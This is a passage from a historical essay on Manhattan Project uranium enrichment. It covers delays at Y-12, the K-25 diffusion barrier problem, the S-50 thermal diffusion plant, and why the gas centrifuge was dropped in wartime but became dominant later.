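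Chemists therefore had to recover as much uranium as they could. After each run, which lasted about a week, crews took the equipment out of the tank and washed the uranium off it. They also burned the carbon linings of the collectors to recover the uranium inside. Recovery was so poor at first that it put the whole plant in doubt. It improved, but Y-12 still permanently lost 17.4% of its Alpha product and 5.4% of its Beta product. If the second loss came on top of the first, more than a fifth of the uranium-235 that the Alpha stage had separated never reached Los Alamos.

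### Where the year and a half went

Y-12 began steady production in January 1944 and shipped the last of the uranium needed for one bomb in July 1945, about eighteen months later. Some of that time went into building more racetracks and learning to run them. The table lists the parts of the plant that ran before the Japanese surrender. For the later Beta buildings, the last column gives the date the building was ready.

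| Part of the plant | Tanks | Approved | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four Alpha racetracks | 384 | March 1943 | April 1944 |
| Fifth Alpha racetrack | 96 | March 1943 | June 1944 |
| First Beta building | 72 | March 1943 | March 1944 |
| Alpha II, four racetracks | 384 | September 1943 | October 1944 |
| Second Beta building | 72 | September 1943 | September 1944 |
| Third Beta building | 72 | May 1944 | May 1945 |

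Each part of Y-12 took 12 to 15 months. Gosling calls the first four Alpha racetracks four months late, but the timetable was very ambitious, and they took no longer than Alpha II, which did not have rusty magnets.

The plant was also too small. According to Berkeley Lab, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, estimated that a bomb would need about 10 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. At the planned 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, Y-12 could have made that in three months. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would take three times as much material as earlier estimates, and Groves responded by doubling the plant. The final requirement was higher still. Popp and colleagues say that Oak Ridge had produced about 70 kg by mid-August 1945, enough for one bomb. If that uranium was 80% uranium-235, the plant as originally planned would have needed more than eighteen months to produce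 it, even without breakdowns.

At the planned rate, then, a bomb of this kind would have taken roughly a year and a half. Y-12 eventually had about 2,500 Alpha beams instead of 2,000, and in 1945 it received partly enriched feed from the other Oak Ridge plants. A beam carries about the same amount of uranium whatever the feed, so doubling the share of uranium-235 in the feed roughly doubles the output. These gains seem to have made up for the breakdowns.

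The magnet failures probably delayed the bomb by only a few weeks to two months. Four racetracks each lost about four months at the start, or about sixteen racetrack-months of work in total. All nine Alpha racetracks together could do that much work in under two months, and faster with enriched feed. The failures may have added a little more delay indirectly, because the Beta operators could not discover their own problems until the Alpha stage gave them material to process.

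The uranium that the chemists failed to recover may have mattered about as much. Without those losses, shipments would have been around 28% larger, and by Wellerstein's figures, Los Alamos would have had enough uranium for a bomb in the second week of June 1945, about five weeks earlier than it did. Some loss was unavoidable, so the delay caused by poor recovery was somewhat shorter.

Together, these delays explain perhaps three of the eighteen months, not counting the insulator failures, whose effect is harder to estimate. Most of the rest came from the small output of each machine and the time needed to build more of them. Groves approved Alpha II six months after the first racetracks. If he had ordered them together, Alpha II might have been running by the spring of 1944, but the manufacturers would have had to supply twice as many tubes and generators in 1943, when they were already struggling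 to equip the first half of the plant.

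## K-25 and the search for a workable barrier

Groves doubled Y-12 in the summer of 1943 partly because of trouble at K-25, another enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. He had counted on K-25 to make bomb-grade uranium by pumping a gas through a porous barrier, but nobody could yet make the barrier. He kept building the plant, and it sent its first product to Y-12 in March 1945, when Los Alamos already had about two-fifths of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

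### How gaseous diffusion works

In a gas, light molecules move slightly faster than heavy ones and hit the walls of their container more often. If a wall has holes so small that molecules pass through one at a time, slightly more of the light ones escape. The chemist Thomas Graham found in 1829 that the rate of escape is inversely proportional to the square root of the molecule's weight.

The project used uranium hexafluoride, the only known uranium compound that turned into a gas easily enough. Each molecule has one uranium atom and six fluorine atoms. All natural fluorine atoms weigh the same, so any difference in weight comes from the uranium: 349 units for a molecule with uranium-235 and 352 for one with uranium-238. At best, then, a barrier multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by

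√(352/349) = 1.0043,

a gain of about 0.4%.

Only the first trace of gas to pass through the barrier is enriched by that much. As light molecules leave, the remaining gas contains a smaller share of them, and by the time half the gas has passed through, the average gain falls to 0.3%. The designers accepted this because they calculated that a cascade works best when each stage lets half its gas through. Pumps send the enriched half up to the next stage and the depleted half back to the stage below.

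Natural uranium has one atom of uranium-235 for every 139 of uranium-238. At 90% enrichment it has nine atoms of uranium-235 for every one of uranium-238, so the cascade has to raise the ratio by a factor of about 1,250. If each stage raises the ratio by 0.3%, that takes about 2,400 stages. Real barriers did worse, and the first laboratory separation achieved only 0.14%, according to the physicist Henry Smyth's official report of 1945, reproduced in Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chapter X. The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*. At that rate the cascade would need about 5,100 stages. The plan the Army adopted in December 1942 had 4,600 stages, and its goal was to produce a kilogram of uranium-235 a day at 90% enrichment.

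Since half the gas goes back at every stage, most of the uranium circulates many times before it leaves. Smyth estimated that the first stage might have to handle 100,000 times the volume of gas that came out of the last stage. K-25 and its later extension had 7.5 million square feet of barrier, or about 70 hectares.

### Why a cascade is slow to start

When operators first fill a cascade, every stage holds natural uranium. They must then run it without withdrawing product until each stage reaches the right enrichment. The upper stages get their uranium-235 from the stages below, a fraction of a per cent at a time, and withdrawing product too early would remove uranium-235 that those stages still need. The bigger the cascade and the more gas it holds, the longer this takes.

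The official history of the Manhattan District, the Army organisation in charge of the work, records a prediction that losing power for even a fraction of a second would shut K-25 down, with the loss of several days' production. The Army therefore built the plant its own 238,000-kilowatt power station, starting in June 1943, three months before work began on the main building.

The engineers divided K-25 into groups of six stages that could run separately, so a finished part could make slightly enriched uranium while crews worked on the rest. Conant objected that a diffusion plant would yield nothing until all of it was running, but this was true only of bomb-grade uranium.

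### What the barrier had to do

The Manhattan District called the barrier the project's "number one problem". It needed billions of tiny holes of nearly the same size, because even a fine crack would let gas stream through without separating. It also had to withstand the pressure difference between its two sides, although every hole weakened it.

Uranium hexafluoride attacks most metals, and it reacts with moisture in the air to form solids that plug the barrier's holes. The barrier had to resist corrosion and plugging for long periods, and factories had to be able to make it by the hectare with the same quality throughout.

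The first barriers from Columbia University separated the isotopes but were weak and corroded. The next came from Edward Norris, an English interior decorator who had developed a fine metal mesh for a spray gun, and Edward Adler of the City College of New York. For a time the Norris–Adler barrier seemed good enough for the plant, but it was brittle, and the engineers' main doubt was whether it would survive in the upper stages. Foster Nix at Bell Telephone Laboratories tried a different approach but also failed to produce a practical barrier.

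On 13 August 1943 Groves told the committee supervising the project that K-25 probably could not enrich uranium beyond 50%. The National Park Service's *K-25 History Center* points out that even 50% was uncertain while no barrier existed. Later that month Groves settled on 36.6% and left the final enrichment to Y-12's calutrons. Gosling explains that this eliminated the most troublesome part of the cascade and was part of the same decision as doubling Y-12.

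The new target meant raising the ratio of the isotopes by a factor of about 80 instead of 1,250, and the number of stages fell from 4,600 to 2,892. The plant saved a smaller share of its pumps and barrier area than of its stages, because the top stages handle little gas. Of the remaining stages, 2,622 were above the feed point, so the designers were counting on each to raise the ratio by about 0.17%, little more than half the theoretical figure.

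### Norris–Adler or the new barrier

Harold Urey, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist who ran the Columbia laboratory, prepared to mass-produce the Norris–Adler barrier despite its faults. Meanwhile, researchers at the plastics company Bakelite had heard about Nix's failures, thought he had not used the latest techniques, and began making their own version. Their barrier wasn't good enough either, but Clarence Johnson, an engineer at the Kellogg company's laboratory in Jersey City, realised that some of Columbia's improvements to the Norris–Adler barrier would also work on Bakelite's. The combined barrier was better than either but still not good enough for the plant.

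Kellogg had set up a separate company, Kellex, to design K-25. The "K" came from Kellex, and "25" was wartime code for uranium-235. On 20 October 1943 Percival Keith, the head of Kellex, proposed switching the development work to Johnson's barrier. Urey objected that this would destroy morale in his laboratory. Two weeks later, Groves decided to continue work on both barriers.

He also asked for British help. Wallace Akers and fifteen members of Britain's diffusion project came and reviewed the work. They agreed that the new barrier might be better, but said that meeting Keith's schedule "would be something of a miraculous achievement". Keith was promising a barrier factory in four months, all the barrier in another four, and production within a year.

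On 16 January 1944 Groves chose the new barrier. The Houdaille-Hershey company had been preparing a factory in Decatur, Illinois, to make the Norris–Adler type, and now had to remove that equipment and refit the factory. Groves was giving up months of preparation for a barrier that nobody had yet made in quantity. According to Gosling, he persisted with K-25 partly because of the money already spent, which was a poor reason. A better reason was that Y-12 was in trouble, with its first racetrack back at the manufacturer for cleaning, and a working barrier might still have put K-25 ahead.

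Hugh Taylor, the Princeton chemist who tested the first barrier samples, found only 5% acceptable. Groves obtained 73 tonnes of metal for the experiments, and by April the acceptable share at two pilot plants had reached 45%. The Department of Energy still describes a continuing "barrier crisis" in the summer of 1944 that threatened to make K-25 useless. In a 1965 interview, Keith gave much of the credit for finishing the plant to a change in the barrier's shape (Nuclear Museum, *Percival Keith's Interview*).

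### A building without its key part

By then the plant was well advanced. According to the Nuclear Museum, Chrysler had agreed in April 1943 to build the tanks that would hold the barrier without knowing what the barrier would be. Solid nickel tanks would have resisted the gas but used up the country's nickel supply. Chrysler worked out how to plate the tanks instead, which took a thousandth as much nickel. One pump manufacturer gave up and two others turned the job down as impossible before Allis-Chalmers agreed to build a factory for pumps whose design was still uncertain.

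Work on the main building began in September 1943. Cranes started lifting its steel frames on 19 January 1944, three days after Groves chose the barrier. Voices of the Manhattan Project's *K-25* estimates that the plant was a third complete before anyone had solved the barrier problem. K-25 had no true pilot plant, because many of the parts did not exist until the full plant was under construction.

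The finished building was four storeys high, U-shaped and half a mile long, with more floor space than any other building in the world. It contained 2,892 tanks, one for each stage. Popp and colleagues say the number of builders peaked at just over 19,600 in April 1944, while the Manhattan District gives a peak of more than 25,000 in May 1945. Both may be right, because by May 1945 crews had also started on an extension called K-27. Roosevelt had approved an estimate of $100 million in December 1942, according to the Department of Energy. The plant ended up costing about five times as much, even though it had far fewer stages than planned.

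Leaks were a danger because the gas in the plant was below atmospheric pressure. Any gap would draw in moist air, and the moisture would clog the barrier. A fingerprint on an inside surface was enough to fail inspection. Between 400 and 600 people spent eight months testing the equipment for leaks and other faults.

The first section was ready for test runs on 17 April 1944, but it had no barrier. Operators trained there with nitrogen and later with another harmless gas. Y-12 National Security Complex's *A look back at Union Carbide’s [first] 20 Years in Nuclear Energy* (2012) dates the first run with uranium hexafluoride to January 1945, when builders had finished only about 60 stages. The table compares Kellex's schedules with what the plant achieved.

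| Enrichment | Schedule of August 1943 | Schedule of August 1944 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | – | 1 January 1945 | by April 1945 (1.1%) |
| 5% | 1 June 1945 | 10 June 1945 | June 1945 (7%) |
| 15% | 1 July 1945 | 1 August 1945 | by September 1945 |
| 23% | – | 13 September 1945 | September 1945 |
| 36% | 23 August 1945 | as soon as possible after that | after September 1945 |

The barrier crisis fell between the two schedules, yet the date for 5% moved by only nine days. The crisis may have caused a longer delay than that, because the first schedule dates from the month when Groves lowered the target for lack of a barrier, and it probably allowed for some of the trouble. A better guide is the nine months between the first section's readiness for test runs and its first uranium. That is an upper limit, since some of the leak testing would have taken place anyway.

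### What the project was short of

By the end of 1941, physicists understood diffusion well enough to work out how many stages a plant needed and how much gas it had to pump, but they could not calculate how to make a good barrier. Nuclear Weapon Archive's chapter compares the search to the trouble with Hanford's slugs. Smyth writes that in both cases people worked mainly by trial and error and kept announcing nearly satisfactory solutions. A really good one came at the last minute and exceeded their hopes.

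Johnson's combination was an insight that might have come sooner if the laboratories had shared their results more widely. Bakelite's researchers started only after Kellex and Union Carbide, Bakelite's owner, had told them what Nix was trying. But the 5% acceptance rate shows that Johnson's idea was not enough by itself. The pilot plants raised that rate by making a great deal of barrier and finding out what went wrong.

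The project was mainly short of experiments, particularly ones large enough to expose manufacturing faults. Factory capacity seems to have been a smaller problem. Groves had high enough priority to get metal and the companies to use it, and he had a barrier factory before he knew which barrier it should make. Refitting the Decatur factory took time, but earlier tests on a larger scale could have made it unnecessary.

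### What K-25 did before August 1945

During the war, K-25 supplied feed for Y-12's calutrons and made no bomb-grade uranium itself. Until well into the spring of 1945, this feed was only slightly richer in uranium-235 than natural uranium.

K-25's contribution probably grew in the last two months. By Wellerstein's figures, Oak Ridge shipped 29% of a bomb's worth in the twelve weeks from early March to late May, then the final 30% in about seven weeks. At the earlier rate, the last of it would have reached Los Alamos in the second half of August, about five weeks later than it did. The richer feed that K-25 was making by June must explain part of the improvement. The rest came from other sources, including Y-12's third Beta building, which started in May.

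An earlier barrier would have helped much more. If K-25 had been making 7% uranium in the autumn of 1944, Y-12 would have had nearly ten times as much uranium-235 in its feed during the months when its output was poorest. The rest of the cascade would also have had to be ready, so starting the first section nine months earlier would have brought the bomb forward by less than nine months, though it could well have saved several. That makes the barrier a binding constraint on the uranium bomb, even though Y-12 did most of that bomb's enrichment.

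## S-50 and the joining of three processes

In the summer of 1944, with K-25 still short of barrier material, Groves started a third enrichment plant, S-50, and had part of it running within ten weeks. S-50 enriched uranium only slightly, from the natural 0.71% uranium-235 to about 0.86%, and its product was useful only because Y-12 could enrich it the rest of the way.

### Three pipes and a lot of steam

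The method, liquid thermal diffusion, uses two upright pipes, one inside the other. Steam heats the inner pipe, water cools the outer one, and liquid uranium hexafluoride fills the narrow space between them. As Gosling explains, the lighter isotope tends to collect near the hot wall and the heavier one near the cold wall. Warm liquid rises and cool liquid sinks, so the lighter isotope gradually builds up at the top, and a taller column separates more. The water pumps are the only moving parts.

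Philip Abelson, a young physicist who had helped discover neptunium, began working on the method in 1940. In *Philip Abelson's Interview* (Voices of the Manhattan Project), he recalls choosing it because it looked simple and might handle fairly large amounts of material. The Uranium Committee soon lost interest, but the Navy, which wanted enriched uranium for submarine engines, gave $2,500 for the work and hired him in June 1941. Abelson also worked out how to make uranium hexafluoride in quantity, and at first his small plant supplied the Columbia scientists developing the rival barrier process.

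In July 1942 a column achieved a separation of 21%, more than a hundred times what K-25's designers later expected from a single stage. But it worked slowly and used a great deal of steam. In January 1943 a group from the committee then running the Army's scientific work visited Abelson's pilot plant in Washington and calculated what it would take to make a kilogram of 90% uranium-235 a day. The plant would need 21,800 columns and take 18 months to build. It would then have to run for 600 days before the top columns were rich enough to yield any product. It would therefore produce no bomb-grade uranium before 1946, and by then it would have cost more than $70 million.

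Groves's memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *The basic apparatus is a column* (2025), gives a minimum of two billion dollars for using thermal diffusion alone. Groves can't have meant the plant the 1943 group considered, which they expected to cost $32.6 million to build and $62,600 a day to run. At that rate, spending two billion would take more than 80 years. Steam was a real problem, though, because S-50 had only a tenth as many columns as that plant, and its designers still planned to use the whole output of K-25's power station.

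### The Navy's exclusion

Relations between the services made it easier to ignore the process. In March 1942 Roosevelt, on Bush's advice, ordered the Navy left out of the bomb project. Bush got on badly with Admiral Harold Bowen, the head of the Naval Research Laboratory, who complained that Bush's organisation was taking his funds. Groves visited the laboratory in September 1942, two days before he took command of the project, and thought the work lacked urgency.

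A year later the Army's scientific committee stopped allocating uranium hexafluoride to the Navy. Groves turned down a Navy order for more in October 1943, and the Army relented only after someone pointed out that the Navy had developed the production method.

The rivalry probably had little effect on the 1943 review, since the reviewers liked the simplicity of the columns and had a sound objection to the long wait. It did more harm afterwards, when Y-12's troubles made any extra source of enriched uranium more valuable. According to Gosling, Groves's knowledge of the Navy's work was out of date when Oppenheimer told him about it in the spring of 1944.

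### Oppenheimer's letter

Abelson was by then building a larger pilot plant of 102 columns at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. He planned to connect them in series, as seven stages, to make one gram a day of uranium at 6% uranium-235. Oppenheimer asked Conant for the Navy's reports in March 1944. He thought that if each column instead worked separately on natural uranium, the plant could make 12 kg a day at 1%.

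One gram of uranium at 6% contains 0.06 grams of uranium-235. Twelve kilograms at 1% contain 120 grams, about 35 grams more than the same weight of natural uranium contains. The 1% product is much too weak for a bomb, but it has far more uranium-235 for another plant to extract.

On 28 April Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that such a plant could raise Y-12's output by 30 or 40%, many months before K-25 was due to start. His figure follows from the feed, since uranium enriched to 1% uranium-235 contains 41% more of that isotope than natural uranium.

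Groves first had to get permission to contact the Navy again. On 31 May he appointed a committee that included Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer, and Eger Murphree, an oil-company engineer, both of whom had looked at Abelson's work in the winter of 1942–43. The committee found that Oppenheimer was right in principle but too optimistic about the numbers, and that an enlarged pilot plant could not supply enough feed for Y-12. It recommended a full-scale plant and estimated that 1,600 columns would cost $3.5 million. Groves approved the plant on 24 June.

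### A copy built in a hurry

To save time, Groves had the contractor, H. K. Ferguson of Cleveland, copy the Navy's plant. Two days after the approval, Groves and the engineers collected the blueprints in Philadelphia. S-50 would have 2,142 columns, in 21 racks of 102. The pipes had to be extremely accurate, and 21 firms turned the work down while two accepted it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *S-50 Plant*.

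Groves's advisers thought construction would take six months. He gave Ferguson four and wanted the first columns working in 75 days. The K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50* says construction began on 6 July, though other accounts give 9 July. It also says Ferguson finished the plant and delivered its first uranium by the end of October, "just 69 days" later, but the end of October is nearly four months after either date. The 69 days fit the period from 9 July to 16 September, when the first rack began operating with about a third of the plant built. Ferguson did not have all the racks ready until January 1945.

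The hurry was dangerous. On 2 September a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride exploded at the Philadelphia plant, where S-50's operators were training. The blast broke nearby steam pipes, and the steam reacted with the uranium hexafluoride to form a corrosive acid that killed two men and injured others. Investigators blamed the type of cylinder, which the Navy was using because the Army had taken the nickel needed for a safer one. Groves stopped the training there, and Abelson moved to Oak Ridge with 15 of his staff.

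When crews started the first rack at Oak Ridge, steam escaped loudly and filled the air. The plant manager would normally have shut the rack down, but he kept it running. In October S-50 made less than 5 kg of product, and for months leaks limited output and forced shutdowns.

In normal operation each of S-50's 21 racks could make about 9 kg a day, for a total of roughly 5,700 kg a month. The plant reached that rate in June 1945, when it made 5,770 kg, and had made 25,630 kg by the time it closed in September. If it kept up the June rate until it closed, it had made only about 7 tonnes by the end of May, or between five and six weeks' production at full rate.

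### What richer feed is worth

S-50, K-25 and Y-12 suited different parts of the enrichment process. S-50 could slightly enrich a lot of uranium soon after starting, but enriching it much further would have taken too long. K-25 could also handle large amounts, and could enrich uranium further as builders finished more stages. Y-12's calutrons could reach bomb grade in two passes from almost any starting enrichment, but they handled very little uranium.

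Y-12 could process only so much uranium a day, so it made sense to feed it uranium containing as much uranium-235 as possible. The table shows how much uranium-235 the Alpha calutrons, Y-12's first stage, would receive in each tonne of feed.

| Feed | Uranium-235 per tonne | Compared with natural uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.71% | 7.1 kg | 1.0 |
| S-50 product, 0.86% | 8.6 kg | 1.2 |
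| K-25 product in April 1945, 1.1% | 11 kg | 1.5 |
| K-25 product in June 1945, 7% | 70 kg | 9.9 |

A calutron fed S-50's product instead of natural uranium collected about a fifth more uranium-235 without more tanks, operators or electricity. Across all nine Alpha racetracks, the gain equaled the output of almost two extra racetracks, and each group of racetracks had taken 12 to 15 months to build.

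The richer feed also made the product purer. Suppose an Alpha calutron normally collects 15 grams of uranium-235 along with 85 grams of stray uranium-238. With the richer feed, it collects about 18 grams of uranium-235 and still about 85 grams of uranium-238. This raises the product from 15% uranium-235 to almost 18%, which leaves less enrichment for the second-stage Beta calutrons to do.

### Nichols's feed schedule

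Nichols, who by then ran the Manhattan District under Groves, coordinated the schedule for where each plant's output should go as the plants improved.

S-50's first product went straight to Y-12. Early in 1945, according to the Manhattan District, the Army decided that K-25 could make better use of it. K-25 could enrich the uranium further before it went to Y-12, where capacity was limited, and the extra uranium-235 also helped fill K-25's cascade, which was still starting up. From March, the uranium passed through S-50, then K-25, then Y-12.

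Nichols could also choose how far K-25 should enrich its product, because operators could withdraw more uranium at a lower enrichment or less at a higher one. Waiting would have let the cascade build up its stock of uranium-235 and run more efficiently, but the calutrons needed feed in the meantime. The Manhattan District acknowledged that K-25 never ran under the best conditions in 1945 because the combined output of K-25 and Y-12 took priority.

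As crews finished more of K-25, the uranium-235 content of its product rose from 1.1% to 23%. It reached 23% only in September 1945, too late for the Hiroshima bomb. At that level, the product was richer than what the Alpha calutrons made from natural uranium, so it could go straight to the Beta calutrons.

The schedule also changed what the Army built. In January 1945 the Army had told K-25's designers to work on extra stages that would enrich the product to about 85% without Y-12. It cancelled them on 16 March because, according to the Manhattan District, the two plants could succeed sooner together than either could alone. Instead, it added the K-27 extension for low enrichment and a fourth Beta building for high enrichment.

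### How much time it saved

Better maintenance and chemistry at Y-12 must explain most of the rise in output during the winter of 1944–45. The Department of Energy mentions these improvements but also says that Nichols's schedule had a lot to do with the rise. That seems to overstate the schedule's effect that winter, because K-25 sent nothing to Y-12 before March and S-50 was leaking. The schedule made more difference in the late spring and summer, when K-25 had richer uranium to send.

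The official history by Hewlett and Anderson estimates that S-50 alone saved about a week. Wellerstein's shipment figures offer a rough check. Oak Ridge shipped 59% of a bomb's worth between early March and 17 July 1945. If all the Alpha feed in that period had been S-50 product rather than natural uranium, the last shipment would have left about three weeks sooner. But S-50 made far too little before June to supply all that feed, and its June output had only a few weeks to get through the other plants. A week is therefore plausible and may be a little high.

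Linking the three processes saved more time than that, because K-25's richer feed accounts for part of the roughly five weeks gained in June and July.

### Why nobody did it sooner

People knew most of the necessary facts in January 1943. The reviewers had seen the columns work, and it followed from how a calutron operates that richer feed would give more product. Murphree suggested using thermal diffusion in place of K-25's lower stages, but he had in mind a much more ambitious plant than S-50, one that would reach 10%, and the committee turned him down.

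The reviewers had asked whether thermal diffusion could make bomb-grade uranium, which it could not. They do not seem to have calculated how much a much smaller enrichment would help Y-12. Yet Groves had already combined two processes when he left the final enrichment of K-25's uranium to the calutrons.

There was at first a good reason to keep the processes separate, which the Manhattan District explains was that each plant had to be able to succeed by itself in case the others failed. But this was a weak argument against S-50, because Y-12 could go back to natural uranium if S-50 failed. The Army would have lost only the money, labour and materials spent on the plant.

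Still, raising Y-12's output by a fifth was worth nothing before 1944, because Y-12 was not yet producing. S-50 could also be built quickly because K-25 already had a power station and, without its barrier, little use for the steam. Once K-25's stages began to start up, the two plants competed for the steam. In February 1945 Groves approved a separate boiler plant for S-50, using surplus boilers that the Navy had meant for warships, but the boiler plant did not start operating until 13 July, four days before the last uranium for the Hiroshima bomb was shipped. Groves later wrote that he should have built S-50 sooner and made it much bigger.

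The best arrangement changed again as K-25 improved. In September 1945 the Army closed S-50 after a study found that its feed for K-25 was no longer worth the cost. By December 1946 K-25 and K-27 together were enriching uranium to about 94%, at roughly the same daily rate as they had with Y-12 that autumn. The Army expected to save more than $2 million a month by doing without most of the calutrons, and it kept only one Beta racetrack running.

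## The gas centrifuge: dropped in wartime, dominant later

In 1941 many American scientists thought the gas centrifuge was the best hope for enriching uranium. It contributed nothing to the bombs of 1945, yet it now does almost all of the world's enrichment. Its early failure is the best reason to think that the project was sometimes held back by a missing idea rather than a shortage of factories.

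### How a spinning cylinder separates isotopes

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas very fast inside a cylinder. The spinning pushes the gas towards the wall, where the heavier molecules concentrate slightly more than the lighter ones, so the gas near the axis contains slightly more uranium-235. The molecules' random motion keeps the two kinds from separating completely.

The atmosphere works in the same way, with gravity in place of the spin, and *Review of the gas centrifuge until 1962. Part I* traces the theory back to the formula for how air pressure falls with height. In still gas at an absolute temperature *T*, the density of molecules of mass *m* at height *h* is proportional to

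exp(−*mgh*/*kT*),

where *g* is the strength of gravity and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Dividing the formula for the heavier isotope by the one for the lighter gives the ratio of the two:

exp(−(*m*₂ − *m*₁)*gh*/*kT*).

Separation in a centrifuge depends on the difference between the molecules' masses, which the fluorine in them does not affect. Diffusion depends instead on the ratio of the masses, which the fluorine brings closer to 1. Popp and colleagues therefore consider the centrifuge particularly suitable for heavy elements.

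Gravity is too weak to be useful for separating uranium isotopes. At ordinary temperatures, a difference of three mass units would change the isotope ratio by only about 1.2% over a kilometre of height. A centrifuge applies a far stronger force and gets a larger effect inside one machine. But each machine handles very little gas, so a plant needs a great many of them.

### Beams's machines

Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, had separated chlorine isotopes in a centrifuge by the late 1930s. According to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, his worst problem was vibration, which threatened to shake the machines apart at certain speeds, though scientists did not think this very serious. The Navy began paying for his work in 1940. At Columbia, Harold Urey's group designed a centrifuge for industrial use, which the electrical company Westinghouse agreed to build.

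In 1941 the centrifuge received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion (Wellerstein 2012, *Zippe's Centrifuges*). The British MAUD committee was sceptical of the centrifuge because it needed precision that engineers had achieved only in a laboratory instrument. But an American review in November 1941 found it practical and further advanced than diffusion. In early 1942 diffusion had a lower priority because its barrier looked so hard to make, according to Atomic Archive's *Continuing Efforts on Isotope Separation*.

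In January 1942 a planning board under Eger Murphree recommended a pilot plant of 24 centrifuges at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. By May there was a plan for a full plant. It was to cost $38 million and make 100 grams of uranium-235 a day from January 1944, according to Army records described in Reed's *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*.

By the autumn Beams's experimental centrifuge was achieving only 60% of the separation that theory predicted. Westinghouse's full-scale model vibrated badly, its seals failed, and its motors, shafts and bearings kept breaking at high speed. The table shows how the estimated size of a plant changed. The machines differed in size, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

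| Date of estimate | Planned output per day | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 1 kg | 22,000 |
| Early 1942 | 1 kg | 40,000–50,000 |
| Early 1942 | 100 g | 6,000 |
| Autumn 1942 | 100 g | up to 25,000 |
| February 1943 | 1 kg, starting from 36.6% uranium-235 | 624 |
| December 1943 | 1 kg | 30,000 |

For a given flow of gas, a machine's separative work increases with the square of the separation it achieves, so a shortfall to 60% of the separation cuts the work to 36%. That alone would raise the number of machines needed from 6,000 to about 17,000, which happens to be the size of a plant that the project's scientific committee discussed in October 1942.

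The estimate of 624 machines is so low because K-25 would have done most of the enrichment first. The centrifuges were to take uranium from 36.6% to 90% in 15 stages, so each stage had to raise the isotope ratio by at least 20%, far more than a diffusion stage could. Combining the two methods was sensible, but it would not have produced a bomb any sooner, since K-25 did not reach 36% until after September 1945.

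### When the work stopped

Accounts give different dates for the end of the centrifuge programme because the project abandoned it in stages. On 12 November 1942, when the committee supervising the project chose which full-scale plants to build, it dropped the centrifuge from the production plans, but research continued on a small budget.

The first pilot machine reached New Jersey on 29 May 1943 and started running in August. The scientific committee cut the programme again in September, and a second machine followed in October. In December the pilot plant received orders to stop at the end of the month, which fits Popp and colleagues' date of "late 1943". On 19 January 1944 Groves told Conant that no further extension of the work was justified. This formally ended the programme, and the Nuclear Museum also dates the loss of Army support to that month.

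The machines were working better by this time. Reed found that a full-scale prototype had run at close to production speed and that the pilot machines had nearly reached the enrichment predicted by theory. Some in the project thought the Army was stopping the wrong method. A letter of 1 January 1944 urged the Army to cut K-25 back or end it. It cited Urey's view that K-25 lagged behind the centrifuge, although his own laboratory was working on K-25's barrier.

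They had a point about the research, since Groves chose K-25's new barrier only three days before he ended the centrifuge work. But K-25 already had a building, a power station and pumps under way, while the centrifuge had two pilot machines. In December, a centrifuge plant was estimated to make 0.4 kg a day by the end of 1945 and 1 kg a day by September 1946. Even at the first rate, the plant would have needed more than four months to make the uranium-235 for a Hiroshima bomb, so its first bomb would not have been ready until the spring of 1946. Stopping in January 1944 was therefore reasonable, though the decision of November 1942 is more open to question.

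### The machine that worked

After the war the United States had working diffusion plants and saw little reason to return to centrifuges. In the Soviet Union, captured German and Austrian scientists continued the research. One of them, the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe, started on centrifuges in 1946, according to Nuclear Engineering International. He and Max Steenbeck, another captured scientist, worked on small machines that were easier to run at high speed. By the early 1950s they had one that was efficient and durable.

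How much the Germans contributed to the Soviet centrifuge is disputed. In Russia the machine was at one time named after a Soviet engineer, Evgeni Kamenev, and Kruglov complains in *Center 813 Producing 235U* that foreign writers exaggerate the German contribution to Soviet enrichment.

The Soviet authorities released Zippe in 1956, and in 1958 he reproduced the machine at Beams's own university in unclassified work. By 1960 American officials were worried that other countries could use it to make bomb material. Burr (2015) describes how they persuaded Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep further research secret. The United States spent the next 25 years improving its own centrifuges. It led the world in their performance but never made them a commercial success (Kemp 2009, *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*).

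Centrifuges eventually became dominant because they use so little electricity. A diffusion plant has to pump gas through thousands of stages, while a centrifuge plant needs far fewer, and each machine takes little power to keep spinning. Diffusion uses about 2,500 kWh for each unit of separative work, and a modern centrifuge uses about 50 kWh. This agrees with Ord, who calls the centrifuge about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. A kilogram of reactor fuel that takes 7.9 units of separative work therefore needs about 20,000 kWh by diffusion and 400 kWh by centrifuge.

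The change still took decades, because the diffusion plants were already built. In France, a centrifuge plant that began commercial operation in 2011 replaced a diffusion plant from 1978. The last large American diffusion plant, at Paducah in Kentucky, closed in May 2013. World Nuclear News' *Paducah enrichment plant to be closed* calls it the last in the world, although the WISE Uranium Project still lists a small one in Argentina with less than 0.2% of Paducah's capacity.

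### Kemp's argument

R. Scott Kemp, who studies nuclear proliferation, argued in "The End of Manhattan" (2012) that the project could have had a working centrifuge during the war. Wellerstein quotes Kemp's claim that a few simple changes "solved essentially all the mechanical problems" of the wartime machines. The techniques behind these changes predated the Manhattan Project, and most dated from around 1900. In Kemp's view, Beams's obstacle was a poor preliminary design that he never fully developed, rather than materials or manufacturing.

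Ord, relying on Kemp, thinks the American and Soviet wartime teams settled on a basic design too quickly and then made only small adjustments to it. The German programme fits this pattern, since Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth chose Beams's type when they took up centrifuges in the autumn of 1941.

Wellerstein blames the way the project organised its research. It tried every method but usually gave each one to one laboratory under one leading scientist, and if that person missed the answer, nobody else was likely to find it. He somewhat overstates how isolated Beams was, since Columbia, Westinghouse and Standard Oil also worked on centrifuges, but they were mostly trying to turn the existing approach into an industrial machine. K-25's barrier had a better chance because several laboratories tried different kinds, and the successful barrier combined two of them.

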